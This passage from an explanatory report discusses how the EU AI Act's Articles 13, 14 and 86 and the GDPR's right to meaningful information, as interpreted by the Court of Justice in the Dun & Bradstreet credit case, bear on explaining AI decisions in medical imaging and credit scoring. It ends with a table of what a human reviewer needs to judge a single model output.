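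The knee patient would have no such right, because Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only as medical devices. A patient in an emergency department might have one, since Annex III includes triage systems. It is unclear how detailed the explanation must be. A bank could describe a credit score's role by saying that it rejects every applicant below a certain score, without explaining the score itself. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively.

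### When the duties apply

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, makes them apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. One reason for these dates was a delay in the technical standards that would help developers comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standard on quality management appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

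The amendment did not change the date for Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is doubtful whether anyone can make much use of the right before then.

Some systems may avoid these duties for much longer. If a company starts selling the knee network before August 2028, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Selling the same network to a hospital that tags nothing would probably not count as a design change, even though the network would be much less accurate there.

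The Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14 for products such as medical devices if other EU law on those products already provides equal or better protection.

### The customer and the credit score

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

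According to the press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

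If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible account of how lenders usually assess customers. The suggestion about different data describes a contrastive explanation, like the one the engineer gets by pasting a tag onto a film. For example, the company might tell the customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then check whether the company had the right dates, and argue that time at an address is a poor reason to refuse someone a phone contract.

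This right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it would not normally cover a diagnosis that a radiologist makes with a network's help.

### What a reviewer needs for one decision

The table lists what a reviewer needs to judge a single transfer decision. "Both" means that users in the studies asked for the item and that EU law requires at least part of it, even if that duty does not apply yet.

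| What the reviewer needs | Who asks for it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model's purpose and what its developers designed it to optimise | Both | Pathologists; Article 13 covers the purpose |
| Its accuracy and known weaknesses | Both | Pathologists and clinicians; Article 13 |
| The training population, and the model's accuracy for patients like this one | Both | Clinicians wanted to know which patients a model suits; Article 13, "when appropriate" |
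| What the model did not know about this patient | Users | Clinicians |
| What drove this output | Users | Clinicians; Article 13 covers only a description of any ability the system has to help explain its output |
| How certain the model is about this output | Users | Clinicians |
| Evidence in the case itself that the reviewer can check | Users | Clinicians wanted to check outputs against their own knowledge; users of the bird app preferred explanations based on visible parts |
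| What change to the case would change the output | Law, in part | The Court of Justice said this could be appropriate, but for the person affected by an automated decision |
| Awareness of over-reliance, and the power to overrule the model | Law | Article 14 |

The information that the AI Act requires developers to give reviewers is mostly about the system in general, while several of the items that only users asked for concern the individual patient. For the knee patient, the most useful item is probably how changing the case affects the output, because a single edit would show the radiologist that the output depends on the tag. The AI Act does not explicitly require developers to give reviewers this kind of information, and the Court suggested it for customers who want to challenge a decision.

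The radiologist would also need to know that this patient differs from those in the training data. The information that Article 13 requires comes with the system, perhaps years before the patient arrives. Someone at the hospital would have to compare the patient's film with the description of the training data, and would find the problem only if that description mentioned the tags.
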